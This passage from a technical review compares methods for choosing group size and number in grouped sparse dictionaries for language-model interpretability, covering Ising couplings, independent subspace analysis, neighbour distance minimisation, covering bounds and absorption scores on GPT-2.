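The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between latents i and j, and is zero exactly when they are independent given all the other latents. For example, if a "football" latent fully explains the connection between "goal" and "referee", their coupling is zero.

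The method groups latents by the absolute value of their couplings, because both positive and negative couplings can indicate a shared feature. If a few latents span a feature's subspace and are active together, their couplings are positive. If each latent covers a different part of the feature, usually only one is active at a time, so the couplings are negative. A diluted feature has a mixture of the two.

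The authors fit the couplings by maximising how well the model predicts each latent from all the others, since computing the probability of whole patterns is impractical for a large dictionary. They add a penalty that removes weak couplings and use a statistical criterion to set its strength. They then sort the latents into groups with a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks. Finally, they run a principal component analysis on each group's coefficients and look for a sharp drop in variance after the first few components as a sign of low-dimensional structure.

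That drop is an unreliable estimate of b because an analysis of coefficients gives every latent its own axis and ignores the angles between the latents' directions. If seven weekday latents are active one at a time, their coefficients span at least six dimensions, even if all seven directions lie in one plane. Choosing b therefore requires multiplying each coefficient by its latent's direction and analysing the resulting contributions.

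Bhalla and colleagues compared the couplings with four simpler measures of similarity, testing whether each could separate three sets of three latents, for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the sets most clearly. Cosine similarity and the correlation of activation strengths did not separate them. Clustering by direction can therefore fail, but a test of nine latents is too small to show that it usually does, and cosine similarity did find the weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral.

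On a full SAE with 32,768 latents, the Ising method found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. The method is therefore useful for finding candidate features, but these results don't show what share of the features it recovers.

The groups also depend on the SAE's sparsity. In a synthetic test, Bhalla and colleagues combined 48 known features, four at a time, and trained SAEs that allowed between 3 and 25 active latents. The couplings formed clean blocks that matched the true features at roughly 8 to 16 active latents. With fewer active latents, the blocks were faint because features shared latents. Single features split into several blocks when more latents were active, so the same 48 features could give quite different estimates of G.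 Bhalla and colleagues call recovering features from a trained SAE unreliable, partly because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

### Grouping with a maximum size

*Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations* (Rosenblum, Zelnik-Manor and Eldar, 2010) addresses a similar problem in signal processing, how to learn a grouped dictionary without knowing which directions belong together. Its method, sparse agglomerative clustering, needs one number in advance, the maximum group size s.

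The algorithm starts with each direction in its own group. At each step, it merges the two groups that are active together on the most signals, considering only pairs whose combined size is at most s. It stops when no merge fits within that limit. The aim is to minimise the number of active groups, summed over all signals.

In one example, s is 2 and four directions represent four signals, with seven non-zero coefficients in all. Directions 1 and 3 share the most signals, so they merge first, and then 2 and 4 merge. Each signal now needs only one group, so the total number of groups used across the signals falls from seven to four. Four is the minimum, since each signal needs at least one group.

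Sparse agglomerative clustering uses only the coefficients, not the directions. *Blind Source Separation Based on Sparsity* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that directions in the same group tend to have non-zero coefficients on the same signals. This works when a feature's directions are active together, but an ordinary SAE may tile a circle with latents that are almost never active together. The clustering then has no basis for merging these latents, whereas the Ising method can still detect their negative couplings.

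After each round of clustering, Rosenblum and colleagues encode the signals again using the new groups and refit each group's directions to the part of the signals that the other groups leave unexplained. They then cluster again, so later rounds can correct earlier mistakes. Clustering a finished SAE once doesn't allow this correction, because the SAE's directions and coefficients were learned without groups.

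The size limit s largely determines the result. The method requires no minimum overlap for a merge, so even directions that are never active together will merge if the combined group stays within the limit. The authors chose this because a larger group gives each signal more directions to use, which can reduce the error even if the group's members have nothing in common. When merging stops, any two groups have more than s directions between them, so at most one group can have s/2 or fewer. For example, with 24,576 latents and s = 6, all but one of the groups must have at least four directions, and G must lie between 4,096 and 6,144, whatever the data. A feature that needs only one direction would therefore almost never get its own group.

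Requiring a minimum overlap would keep unrelated latents apart, but it would bring back the problem of choosing a threshold. Sparse agglomerative clustering can help choose which latents to group once b is known, but it can't estimate b.

### A comparison on known features

Jerpelea and Ananthram tested whether grouping the latents of an ordinary SAE works as well as training a grouped dictionary from the start. Their synthetic data had 128 features in a 128-dimensional space, with four active in each sample. Half the features were straight lines and half were curved shapes such as circles and helices. They made one version in which the features occurred independently and another in which some tended to occur together.

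The grouped dictionary had 256 groups of three directions, with four groups active at a time. The SAE had the same number of parameters and 12 active latents, to match the grouped dictionary's 12 active coordinates. Two methods then grouped the SAE's latents based on when and how strongly they were active. One is called ValuePCA. The other uses partial correlation, which measures how much two latents vary together once the influence of the other latents is removed. An Ising coupling does much the same for on-off patterns.

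The score is R², the share of a feature's variation that its best-matching unit reproduces, averaged over features:

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE latents grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Grouped dictionary | 0.77 | 0.77 |

When features occur independently, either way of grouping recovers well over half of the grouped dictionary's advantage over single latents. Correlation between features reduces ValuePCA's gain from 0.24 to 0.05, because latents from different features then appear to belong together. Partial correlation keeps most of its gain, as expected of a measure that discounts indirect links. But it can't discount the direct link between two features that tend to occur together, whose latents stay correlated even after accounting for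 every other latent. Such pairs are common in real text, so the scores on correlated features are probably the better guide to language models.

The comparison gives the grouped dictionary an advantage because Jerpelea and Ananthram set b to the dimension of the largest feature and k to the true number of active features, which someone working with a real model would still be trying to find. With the wrong b, the dictionary might have lost some or all of its lead. The scores measure how well each method reproduces a feature, not how accurately the clusters would have estimated the number of features or their dimensions.

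Before working with grouped dictionaries, the same authors tried to recover curved features from several kinds of SAE trained on vision models, using correlations between latents and couplings like those in the Ising method. They report that neither approach worked well.

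## Estimates from independent subspace analysis

Clusters of SAE latents carry over the SAE's mistakes. Independent subspace analysis (ISA), a signal-processing technique from the late 1990s, instead fits groups of directions directly to the data. Coordinates within a group may depend on one another, but the groups must be independent. Some versions also estimate the size of each group, so in principle they could supply both b and G.

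### The model and its fixed-size form

The usual example is a party recorded by several microphones. Independent component analysis (ICA), the older method, separates the voices on the assumption that everyone speaks independently. If the guests are talking in small groups, the voices within a conversation depend on each other, and ISA tries to recover whole conversations instead. The model is

$$x = As, \qquad s = (s_1, \dots, s_M)$$

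where x is the recorded signal and A is an unknown mixing matrix. Each source $s_m$ is a vector with one or more coordinates, and the sources are independent of each other. ICA is the case in which every source has one coordinate. *Identification of Matrix Joint Block Diagonalization* (2020) states the usual condition on A, full column rank, which means that the sources can't have more coordinates in total than x has.

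Most methods first whiten the data, rescaling it so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. This leaves only a rotation (possibly with a reflection) to estimate, which ISA does by minimising the sum of the groups' entropies. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The dependence between groups equals this sum minus the entropy of the whole vector, which a rotation doesn't change. Like reconstruction error, the sum can't be used to choose the group sizes. Merging two groups never raises it, so a single group containing everything is always among the best solutions.

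Early work therefore fixed the size by hand. Hyvärinen and Hoyer, in *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, took patches of 16 × 16 pixels from photographs of wildlife scenes, reduced them to 160 dimensions and set the subspace dimension to four, which gave 40 subspaces. In their model, the probability of a group's code depends only on its length:

$$\log p(s_m) = -\alpha \lVert s_m \rVert + \beta$$

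Maximising the likelihood therefore minimises the sum of the code lengths, which is the group lasso penalty used in grouped dictionaries.

Each learned direction looks like a small patch of stripes. The four directions in a subspace have about the same orientation, stripe width and position in the image, but their stripes are shifted relative to one another. The length of the code therefore indicates whether stripes of a certain orientation are present, regardless of exactly where the light and dark bands fall. Complex cells in the visual cortex respond similarly.

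The data did not determine the choice of four directions per subspace. Older models of complex cells use two, which is enough to make the response insensitive to the shift of the bands. Hyvärinen and Hoyer report that four make the response much more tolerant of changes in position. The chosen size thus partly determines which feature a group represents, and a group that is easy to interpret may still have the wrong size. In the same paper, they tried a version without separate groups, in which every direction belongs to overlapping neighbourhoods of nine on a grid, and found that these neighbourhoods behaved much like the subspaces.

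### Irreducible subspaces and unknown block sizes

A fixed subspace size causes trouble when the sources differ in dimension. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis ran three ICA algorithms 100 times on mixtures of a two-dimensional source and a one-dimensional source. None of the runs recovered the original mixing matrix, although two of the algorithms found the right subspaces once their output was correctly reordered.

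Instead of fixing the size of each source, Theis requires each source to be irreducible, meaning that no invertible linear map splits off a lower-dimensional part that is independent of the rest. If the data have finite covariance and no independent Gaussian part, the decomposition into irreducible sources is unique up to the order of sources of equal size and the choice of axes inside each source. The data therefore determine the number of groups and the size of each. Theis sketched the proof, and Gutch and Theis (2012), in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, later proved uniqueness for data with finite covariance.

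Gaussian sources need separate treatment because two independent Gaussian coordinates of equal variance stay independent under any rotation, so independence alone can't determine the axes. Theis's more general theorem groups all the Gaussian directions into one part, which is unique but can't be divided uniquely into smaller parts.

This definition of irreducible is looser than the one Engels and colleagues use for language models. Theirs also excludes mixtures, such as the code for dog breeds. Under Theis's definition, that code can be a single irreducible source, because the presence of one breed rules out the others.

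To find the groups, Theis uses fourth-order statistics, since whitening has already removed ordinary correlation. For whitened coordinates, the method computes

$$C^{(ij)}_{kl} = \mathbb{E}[x_i x_j x_k x_l] - \delta_{ik}\delta_{jl} - \delta_{il}\delta_{jk} - \delta_{ij}\delta_{kl}$$

where δ is 1 if its two indices are equal and 0 otherwise. The subtracted terms are what Gaussian data would give. For a point moving evenly around a circle, with coordinates √2 cos θ and √2 sin θ, the correlation is zero, but the average of $x_1^2 x_2^2$ is 0.5 where independent coordinates would give 1. The corresponding entry is −0.5, which reveals that the two coordinates belong together.

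In the sources' own coordinates, an entry can differ from zero only if all four indices belong to the same source. Each pair (i, j) gives one matrix, and all these matrices have the same blocks along the diagonal. The algorithm looks for a rotation that reveals the blocks:

1. Whiten the data and compute the matrices.
2. Find the rotation that brings all of them as close as possible to diagonal form, ignoring the groups.
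3. Average the rotated matrices and set entries below a threshold to zero.
4. Reorder the coordinates so that the remaining entries form blocks. The sizes of the blocks are the sizes of the groups.

Ignoring the groups in step 2 is partly justified by a proof that certain block-diagonal solutions are local minima of the simpler diagonalisation problem, though that problem may have other minima. Step 3 is needed because sampling error leaves no entry exactly zero, so without a threshold everything would end up in one block.

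In a test on 100 artificial matrices of size 40 × 40 with added noise, the algorithm correctly found ten blocks with sizes from 1 to 6. It did less well when it had to estimate the matrices from data. With 10,000 samples of a ten-dimensional mixture, the true sizes were 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, but the algorithm found 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 because it split one two-dimensional source into two one-dimensional ones. Theis describes the method as quite sensitive to the threshold.

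### ICA first, then clustering

A simpler approach is to run ordinary ICA and then sort its one-dimensional components into groups. Jean-François Cardoso conjectured in the 1990s that this would solve the ISA problem. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, proved that it does when every source u satisfies

$$H\Big(\sum_i w_i u_i\Big) \ge \sum_i w_i^2 H(u_i) \quad \text{whenever } \sum_i w_i^2 = 1$$

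Here H is entropy and the $u_i$ are the source's coordinates. The condition says that mixing the coordinates never gives a lower entropy than their weighted average. ICA minimises the sum of the entropies of single coordinates, and under this condition mixing coordinates, whether from one source or several, cannot lower that sum. The sources' own coordinates are therefore among ICA's best solutions, and the only remaining step is to sort the coordinates by source. The proof allows sources of different sizes.

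Sources whose distribution looks the same after any rotation meet the condition, so a circle with all angles equally likely qualifies. In two dimensions, symmetry under a quarter turn is enough. Twelve equally common months, evenly spaced around a circle with matching scatter around each, have that symmetry, but seven weekdays do not. Some two-dimensional sources whose coordinates are only weakly dependent also qualify. These conditions are sufficient, but the method often works without them.

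In *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the ‘Curse of Dimensionality’*, Szabó and Lőrincz (2007) sort components using a matrix of pairwise dependence. For each pair, they apply two cosine functions to both components, correlate the results and add up the absolute values. They then link pairs whose entry exceeds a threshold, just as Engels and colleagues linked SAE latents by cosine similarity.

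Suppose ICA has returned four components with these dependences:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **2** | 0.60 | – | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| **3** | 0.03 | 0.04 | – | 0.12 |
| **4** | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | – |

A threshold of 0.20 links only components 1 and 2, giving three groups of sizes 2, 1 and 1. A threshold of 0.08 also links components 3 and 4, giving two groups of size 2. Below 0.05, the link between components 1 and 4 joins all four into one group. The number of groups a designer would plan for therefore depends on the threshold, which the theory doesn't specify.

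More data would show whether the 0.12 correlation is real. Chance produces correlations of about 0.1 with 100 samples and about 0.01 with 10,000. But with 10,000 samples, the 0.05 correlation is probably real too, in which case the four components form one irreducible source. The uniqueness theorem is useful only if some dependences are exactly zero.

In simulations, Szabó and Lőrincz mixed six three-dimensional shapes, ten two-dimensional cartoon faces or ten letters of the alphabet. These sources were independent by construction, so the dependencies between groups were exactly zero. With 20,000 samples, the average error was below 1% on a scale where 100% is the worst possible. These results use the best threshold for each run, which they could identify because they knew the true sources. The best threshold varied by a factor of about five for the faces and about two for the letters.

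Póczos, Szabó and colleagues, in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, instead grouped the components with a graph-clustering algorithm. It recovered ten sources of two to five dimensions almost perfectly from 30,000 samples. They also applied it to 4,800 computer-generated face images, reduced to 60 dimensions. In this test they set the number of subspaces to four, and the resulting subspaces corresponded mostly to the mouth, the eyebrows, the eyes and the facial profile.

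Any method that compares components two at a time can miss a group. For example, if two independent components are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a third is their product, then every pair is independent even though any two determine the third. Póczos and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise dependence isn't always enough, but find it often works in practice.

*Hierarchical Extraction of Independent Subspaces of Unknown Dimensions* (Gruber, Gutch and Theis, 2009) starts from an algorithm that needs to know the subspace sizes and often gets stuck in a poor solution. To find the groups, it runs the algorithm many times and keeps the subspaces that recur, on the idea that those belonging to the best solution turn up more often than others. This makes the algorithm more reliable and removes the need to know the sizes in advance.

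### A modern version for language models

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) applies a closely related idea to language models. Its method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), learns a rotation of the activation space and splits the rotated coordinates into consecutive subspaces whose sizes add up to d. Training minimises the average distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour, measured separately within each subspace.

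A three-dimensional example shows why this works. Suppose one set of three features lies in the horizontal plane, another set of two lies along the vertical axis, and at most one feature from each set is active at a time. Seen from above, the activations fall on three lines, so each point has closer neighbours than it does from the side, where the activations fill a plane. Shorter distances between neighbours mean lower entropy, so NDM approximately minimises the same sum of entropies as ISA.

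NDM sets subspace sizes by merging. It starts with small subspaces of equal size and trains the rotation for a while. It then estimates the mutual information between each pair of subspaces, divides it by the pair's total number of dimensions, and merges pairs for which the result exceeds a threshold. It repeats training and merging until no pair exceeds the threshold. Every final size is therefore a multiple of the starting size.

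Huang and Hahn tested this on small networks trained to compress known sets of features, where at most one feature in each set was active at a time. NDM found the right number of subspaces and the sizes they expected in two of the four networks, and came close in the other two. In one of the successful networks, the normalised mutual information was at least 0.49 between subspaces that belonged together and below 0.03 between all others, so any threshold between 0.03 and 0.49 would have worked.

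NDM can overstate a subspace's dimension even when it succeeds. One network compressed 40 features, in two sets of 20, into 12 dimensions. NDM divided the space into two six-dimensional subspaces, but the network had used only five dimensions for each set. The estimates were too high because NDM has to assign every dimension to some subspace, including unused ones.

For GPT-2 Small, NDM started from 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions. The true sizes are unknown, so the authors tested whether a single piece of information, such as the previous token, is confined to one subspace. They replaced one subspace's contents at a time with values from an altered prompt and measured how the effect on the output was spread over the subspaces. A score of 0 means an even spread, a score near 1 means that a single subspace accounts for nearly all of it, and they consider anything above 0.6 good. With the other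 settings at their best values, the threshold had this effect:

| Merging threshold | Subspaces in layers 4, 6, 8 and 9 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0.66 |
| 0.03 | 9, 9, 9, 10 | 0.65 |
| 0.04 | 11, 11, 12, 13 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 12, 15, 14, 15 | 0.71 |

The scores show that the subspaces are meaningful. They scored higher overall than random rotations, which scored 0.21, and subspaces built from clusters of SAE latents, which scored at most 0.56, although the clusters did better on some individual tests. But the scores for 11 and 15 subspaces are barely different, so they are of little use for choosing the number or size of subspaces.

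At the 0.04 threshold, layer 4 had 11 subspaces of 32 to 128 dimensions. A 64-dimensional subspace held the previous token, a 32-dimensional one held the position in the text, and another 32-dimensional one held the topic. Five others, which together took up 512 of the 768 dimensions, all held the last few tokens in slightly different ways. The method can't produce subspaces smaller than 32 dimensions, so it can't distinguish a feature that needs two dimensions from one that needs twenty. Huang and Hahn expect the model to also hold variables with few possible values, such as sentiment, in much smaller subspaces.

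### How far the estimates carry over

ISA's limit on the number of coordinates is a serious obstacle to using it for sparse dictionaries, because under superposition no rotation can give each feature its own coordinates. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so ISA could divide them into at most 128 groups of six, while Dalili and Mahdavi's dictionary for the same model has 4,096.

NDM puts superposition inside the subspaces. In the network with 40 features, it finds two groups that can both be active on the same input. A sparse dictionary with b = 1, G = 40 and k = 2 would reproduce the same activations exactly, with each group matching one feature. Both descriptions are correct, but they imply very different choices of b and G. The number of subspaces NDM finds is closer in meaning to k than to G, since it counts the things that can vary independently on one input.

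Huang and Hahn suggest that each of their feature sets corresponds to one irreducible feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues. That seems wrong for sets in which only one feature is active at a time, because those sets meet the mixture condition and so count as reducible. An ISA estimate of b can therefore be far too large for a dictionary meant to separate such features.

Features that tend to occur together cause the same error. Goals and referees, for example, are dependent but distinct features. Huang and Hahn note that their method might merge a city's country and continent, since the country largely determines the continent, and they avoided testing on such attributes. Raising the threshold doesn't reliably help, because two distinct features that nearly always occur together can be more strongly dependent than the two coordinates of a circle.

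ISA is better suited to examining a single cluster or group that may contain several features. A group with b = 6 might hold three independent two-dimensional features, which fit within its six dimensions without superposition. Theis's algorithm could look for a 2 + 2 + 2 split, whereas the separability index that Engels and colleagues compute examines only one plane at a time. The analysis would have to include inputs on which the group is inactive. If it used only active inputs, the absence of two features would guarantee the presence of the third, making independent features look dependent.

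## One dimension for every group: what happens when it is too small or too large

Features need different numbers of dimensions, but most grouped dictionaries use the same dimension b for every group. Fel and colleagues mostly use three for DINOv3, while Dalili and Mahdavi use six for GPT-2 and eight for Mistral 7B. With any single b, some features will have more dimensions than their group and others fewer.

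### How many directions it takes to cover a feature

The extreme case of a group that is too small is b = 1, an ordinary SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi ask how many directions it needs to reconstruct one feature to within an error ε, if at most k directions may be active for that feature at a time. They hold the feature's strength fixed at t, so it lies on a sphere of radius t inside its own subspace, which has $d_i$ dimensions. When k is smaller than $d_i$, the number of directions N satisfies

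$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d_i-k)/k}$$

where C doesn't depend on ε. When k is at least $d_i$, the problem disappears, because $d_i$ directions reconstruct the feature exactly.

The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a subspace, and the points of the sphere within ε of that subspace form a thin band whose area is at most proportional to $(ε/t)^{d_i - k}$. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose up to k of N directions, so at most $kN^k$ bands must together cover the feature. Solving for N gives the bound.

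For a circle, $d_i = 2$. If only one direction may be active, the dictionary can at best project each point onto the nearest of N lines through the centre. With evenly spaced lines, the worst-placed point is 90/N degrees from its nearest line, which gives an error of sin(90°/N) times the radius. Reducing this error to 10% of the radius takes 16 lines, and reducing it to 1% takes 158. An SAE with a ReLU would need 32 latents for the 10% target, because each latent covers only half a line. If two directions may be active together, any two that aren't parallel reconstruct the whole circle with no error.

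The bound rises steeply with dimension. For a feature that fills six dimensions, cutting the error tenfold multiplies the bound by 100,000 if one direction may be active, by 100 if two may, and by 10 if three may.

The same area argument works for groups. If k groups of b directions can be active for the feature, the exponent becomes $(d_i - kb)/k$, and the bound applies only when kb is below $d_i$. With b = 4, a six-dimensional feature therefore needs many groups if only one can be active at a time, but two groups are enough if both can be active together. So setting b too small does limited harm as long as the dictionary can use additional active groups for the feature.

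The steep growth also depends on the feature's shape. The proof assumes that the feature covers a patch of the sphere, so that it can vary in every direction within its subspace. Isolated points and curves don't meet this assumption, even when they span six dimensions. If the seven weekdays are isolated points, seven single directions cover them exactly. For a curve, the number of single directions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, as for a circle.

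Dalili and Mahdavi compared the bound with 726 temporal components that an SAE had reconstructed from GPT-2's activations. Ten principal components accounted for 90% of the variance in these temporal components. They approximated each temporal component with the best of N decoder directions and found that the largest error fell slowly as N grew. For ten dimensions and one active direction, the bound's scaling implies that doubling N lowers the error by about 7%. They fitted the height of the theoretical line to the data, so the comparison tests only the line's slope.

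### Halving the active budget

The synthetic test provides the strongest evidence that the active budget matters. Halving the SAE's active latents from 64 to 32 raised the number of latents representing a 16-dimensional feature from 31.8 to 646.8. Each activation combined four features. If the feature dimensions are spread evenly from 1 to 16, four features need about 34 coordinates on average, which 64 active latents usually cover but 32 often don't.

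Grouped dictionaries with the same 4,096 directions needed far fewer units. With b = 16 and 64 active coordinates, a 16-dimensional feature used 1.2 groups on average. With b = 8 and 32 active coordinates, the feature used 2.1 groups, close to the minimum of two. Both dictionaries had four active groups, one for each feature present.

The share of variance explained within each feature's subspace shows what the counts leave out:

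| Dictionary | 1 dimension | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 12 dimensions | 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 64 active latents | 99.5% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.6% | 92.6% |
| SAE, 32 active latents | 99.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 47.1% |
| b = 16, 64 active coordinates | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 95.6% |
| b = 8, 32 active coordinates | 91.6% | 96.0% | 97.6% | 84.1% | 83.0% |

With the smaller budget, the groups of eight degraded more evenly than the SAE. They lost about a sixth of the variance of features with 12 or 16 dimensions, which need two of the four active groups. They also did worse on one-dimensional features, probably because larger features sometimes used the group that a smaller one required.

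The SAE count depends on how much each latent contributes, whereas the count for grouped dictionaries is the number of groups whose combined directions span 90% of the feature's subspace. By the second count, a one-dimensional feature inside a group of 16 scores a perfect 1.0 even if the group also holds several other features. So although the test is good evidence about groups that are too small, it provides no evidence that 16 dimensions is not too large.

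### Extra directions under an L1 penalty

An L1 penalty on the coefficients encourages splitting a feature even when enough directions may be active. Suppose the dictionary has one direction along each axis of the feature's subspace, and training minimises half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The best code shrinks every coefficient by λ, which leaves an error of λ along each axis. Together, these errors form a residual vector of length λ√$d_i$ along a diagonal.

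A new direction stays unused only if its overlap with the leftover is at most λ. A direction along that diagonal has an overlap of λ√$d_i$, which is larger, so using it lowers the loss. Take a point of length 1 on the diagonal of a plane, with λ = 0.1:

| | Coefficients | Half the squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two axes | 0.607 and 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.121 | 0.131 |
| One diagonal direction | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.095 |

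The diagonal direction adds nothing to what the dictionary can represent, but it lowers the loss by more than a quarter at this point. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that such extra directions lower the average loss when λ is below t/√$d_i$. They also show that an SAE can't settle on a set of axes plus spare copies of them, because turning a copy even slightly towards the diagonal lowers the loss.

The proof assumes that the SAE finds the best coefficients for every input, which a real encoder may not be able to do. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports experiments with trained SAEs that agree with the theory in one case and not in another. On hollow spheres, where every point has the same length, the loss kept falling as the SAEs gained latents. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, ten times as many latents cut the loss by roughly 11%, and the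 improvement continued to at least 10,000 latents. But when the length varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

A likely reason is that a ReLU latent has a fixed threshold. A threshold high enough to limit the latent to a narrow arc at length 2 stops it from responding at all at length 0.5, while one low enough for the short vectors makes it respond to a wide arc at length 2. Real features often vary in strength, as the cone-shaped weekday cluster in GPT-2 does, so the L1 incentive may cause less splitting in practice than the theorem suggests.

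Neither result shows what happens under top-k selection, where the SAE keeps a fixed number of latents and there is no penalty on the size of their coefficients. Top-k selection may still favor latents aimed directly at a point, because one such latent uses one active slot where two axes would use two, which leaves a slot for another feature.

Experiments on top-k SAEs give mixed results. In the test with 64 active latents, the SAE used about two latents per dimension, as a set of axes would. But when Dalili and Mahdavi trained top-k SAEs with four active latents on a single circle, sphere or helix, each latent covered a small region, although four active latents are enough for any of these shapes. Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Llama-3.1-8B, meaning that a feature takes many more latents than it has dimensions, but this result is an average over five kinds of SAE, two of which use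 top-k selection. Their weekday plots also show that top-k SAEs divide the space by angle, which would let latents cover narrow arcs at any strength.

Groups remove the L1 incentive, because selection depends only on the length of a group's code and the penalty is the same for every direction inside the group. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single feature with one active group and b at least $d_i$, the best dictionary puts the whole feature in one group. The proof relies on an extra penalty that discourages unused dimensions. It places no upper limit on b, but only because there is no second feature to fill the spare dimensions.

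### How spare dimensions lead to merging

With many features, a group's spare dimensions rarely go unused. Suppose a group with b = 3 represents a feature that needs only one direction. Whenever the group is active, training pushes its other two directions to reduce the error by fitting whatever the other groups leave unreconstructed. These directions may end up aligned with other features.

Features can share a group without loss of accuracy if their dimensions add up to b or less, so a three-dimensional group can hold either a line and a circle or three lines. Sharing also has a small benefit, since two features that share a group need only one active group when both are present.

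Jerpelea and Ananthram found groups of three that held up to three lines, even though their dictionary had 256 groups for 128 features. Putting two lines in the same group would rarely have reduced the number of active groups, because each sample contained only four of the 128 features. If features occur independently, two particular ones coincide about once in 1,350 samples. They don't report how many groups merged features, so the experiment shows that merging can happen even under conditions that should discourage it, but not how often. They tried to prevent merging by mixing group sizes, without success.

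A second experiment in the same paper shows more directly that the spare dimensions are responsible. A crosscoder is a dictionary that reconstructs the activations of two models from one shared code, using a separate decoder for each model. Jerpelea and Ananthram used 64 features that both models shared and 32 that were exclusive to each. The grouped crosscoder often put a feature exclusive to one model into the same group as a feature exclusive to the other. An ordinary crosscoder has little opportunity to do this because both decoders multiply the same number, so the two features would have to appear together at the same strength. In a group, one decoder can use some coordinates while the other uses the rest.

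It's harder to say what counts as merging in a language model. One group of six in Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 dictionary responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of the group's subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi present this as a single temporal concept. It is probably several features by the test that Engels and colleagues propose, since a word is rarely both a weekday and a year.

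Wide groups may also be harder to describe. Dalili and Mahdavi had a language model write an explanation of each group or latent from examples, then use it to predict where else that group or latent would be active. The predictions were right 83.2% of the time for groups of six and 86.3% to 88.4% of the time for latents from three kinds of SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group is harder to capture in a single description when it combines related values.

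A group with low effective rank can still merge unrelated features. The average stable rank of groups in DINOv3 stayed at about three when Fel and colleagues allowed up to 16 dimensions, but three unrelated lines of equal variance also have a stable rank of three. A group of three features has a stable rank of only 1.25 if one common feature accounts for 80% of the variance and two rare ones account for 10% each.

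### Absorption

Dalili and Mahdavi compare group sizes in GPT-2 using absorption, a fault in which a general latent fails to activate on some of its own cases because more specific latents activate in its place. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) first described absorption in ordinary SAEs, in *A is for Absorption*. They found a latent that appeared to detect words starting with S but stayed inactive on the word "short". A latent specific to "short" was active instead and carried the information about the first letter.

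Absorption reduces the number of active latents. The word "short" always starts with S, so representing both facts separately takes two latents. If the "short" latent's direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction, one latent is enough and the reconstruction is just as good. Chanin and colleagues showed this with four synthetic features. An SAE recovered all four exactly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only in the presence of another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Splitting a letter into an uppercase and a lowercase latent is less harmful, because each latent still covers a recognisable category.

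The standard absorption score uses a linear probe to find the direction that encodes a given first letter in the activations. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, then chooses the main latents, starting with the one that best predicts the letter and adding others as long as each clearly improves the prediction. Dalili and Mahdavi report two versions of the score. Mean absorption is the share of the letter's representation that other latents supply when the main ones fall short. Full absorption is the share of cases in which every main latent is inactive and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the representation.

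They also apply the scores to ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. Here the general feature is membership of the family, and the specific features are members such as Monday. A group that holds the whole family can avoid this kind of absorption, because it is active for every weekday and its code identifies the day. A group of six could not hold all the words that start with S, so the best group size should differ between first letters and families.

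### The GPT-2 width sweep

Dalili and Mahdavi trained dictionaries with b = 2, 4, 6 and 8 on layer 7 of GPT-2, always with 12,288 directions. Mean absorption for groups of two and six was as follows (lower is better):

| Active coordinates | First letter, b = 2 | First letter, b = 6 | Family, b = 2 | Family, b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 19.3% | 7.9% |
| 60 | 15.4% | 15.9% | 29.2% | 5.5% |
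| 120 | 12.3% | 15.1% | 51.4% | 25.5% |
| 240 | 17.8% | 14.8% | 78.9% | 36.6% |

At 30 active coordinates, the two scores move in opposite directions, as expected. Reducing the group size from six to two cuts first-letter absorption in half but more than doubles family absorption. The family result holds at every budget, but the first-letter gap almost vanishes at 60 active coordinates and reverses at 240. It also reverses in the larger dictionary with 24,576 directions and 120 active coordinates, where the same reduction raises first-letter absorption from 11.3% to 13.9%.

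The first-letter score has another weakness when used to compare group sizes. Dalili and Mahdavi compute it on single coordinates, even for grouped dictionaries, so rotating a group's axes could change the score without changing what the group represents. The family score doesn't have this problem because they compute it on whole groups.

The larger difficulty is that both budgets are fixed, so k and G fall as b rises. With 30 active coordinates, groups of two allow 15 active groups and groups of six allow only five. Sorting the family scores by the number of active groups k gives a different picture:

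| Active groups k | b = 2 | b = 4 | b = 6 | b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | – | 7.9% | – |
| 10 | – | – | 5.5% | – |
| 15 | 19.3% | 28.1% | – | 5.1% |
| 20 | – | – | 25.5% | – |
| 30 | 29.2% | 36.0% | – | 50.5% |
| 40 | – | – | 36.6% | – |
| 60 | 51.4% | 57.4% | – | – |
| 120 | 78.9% | – | – | – |

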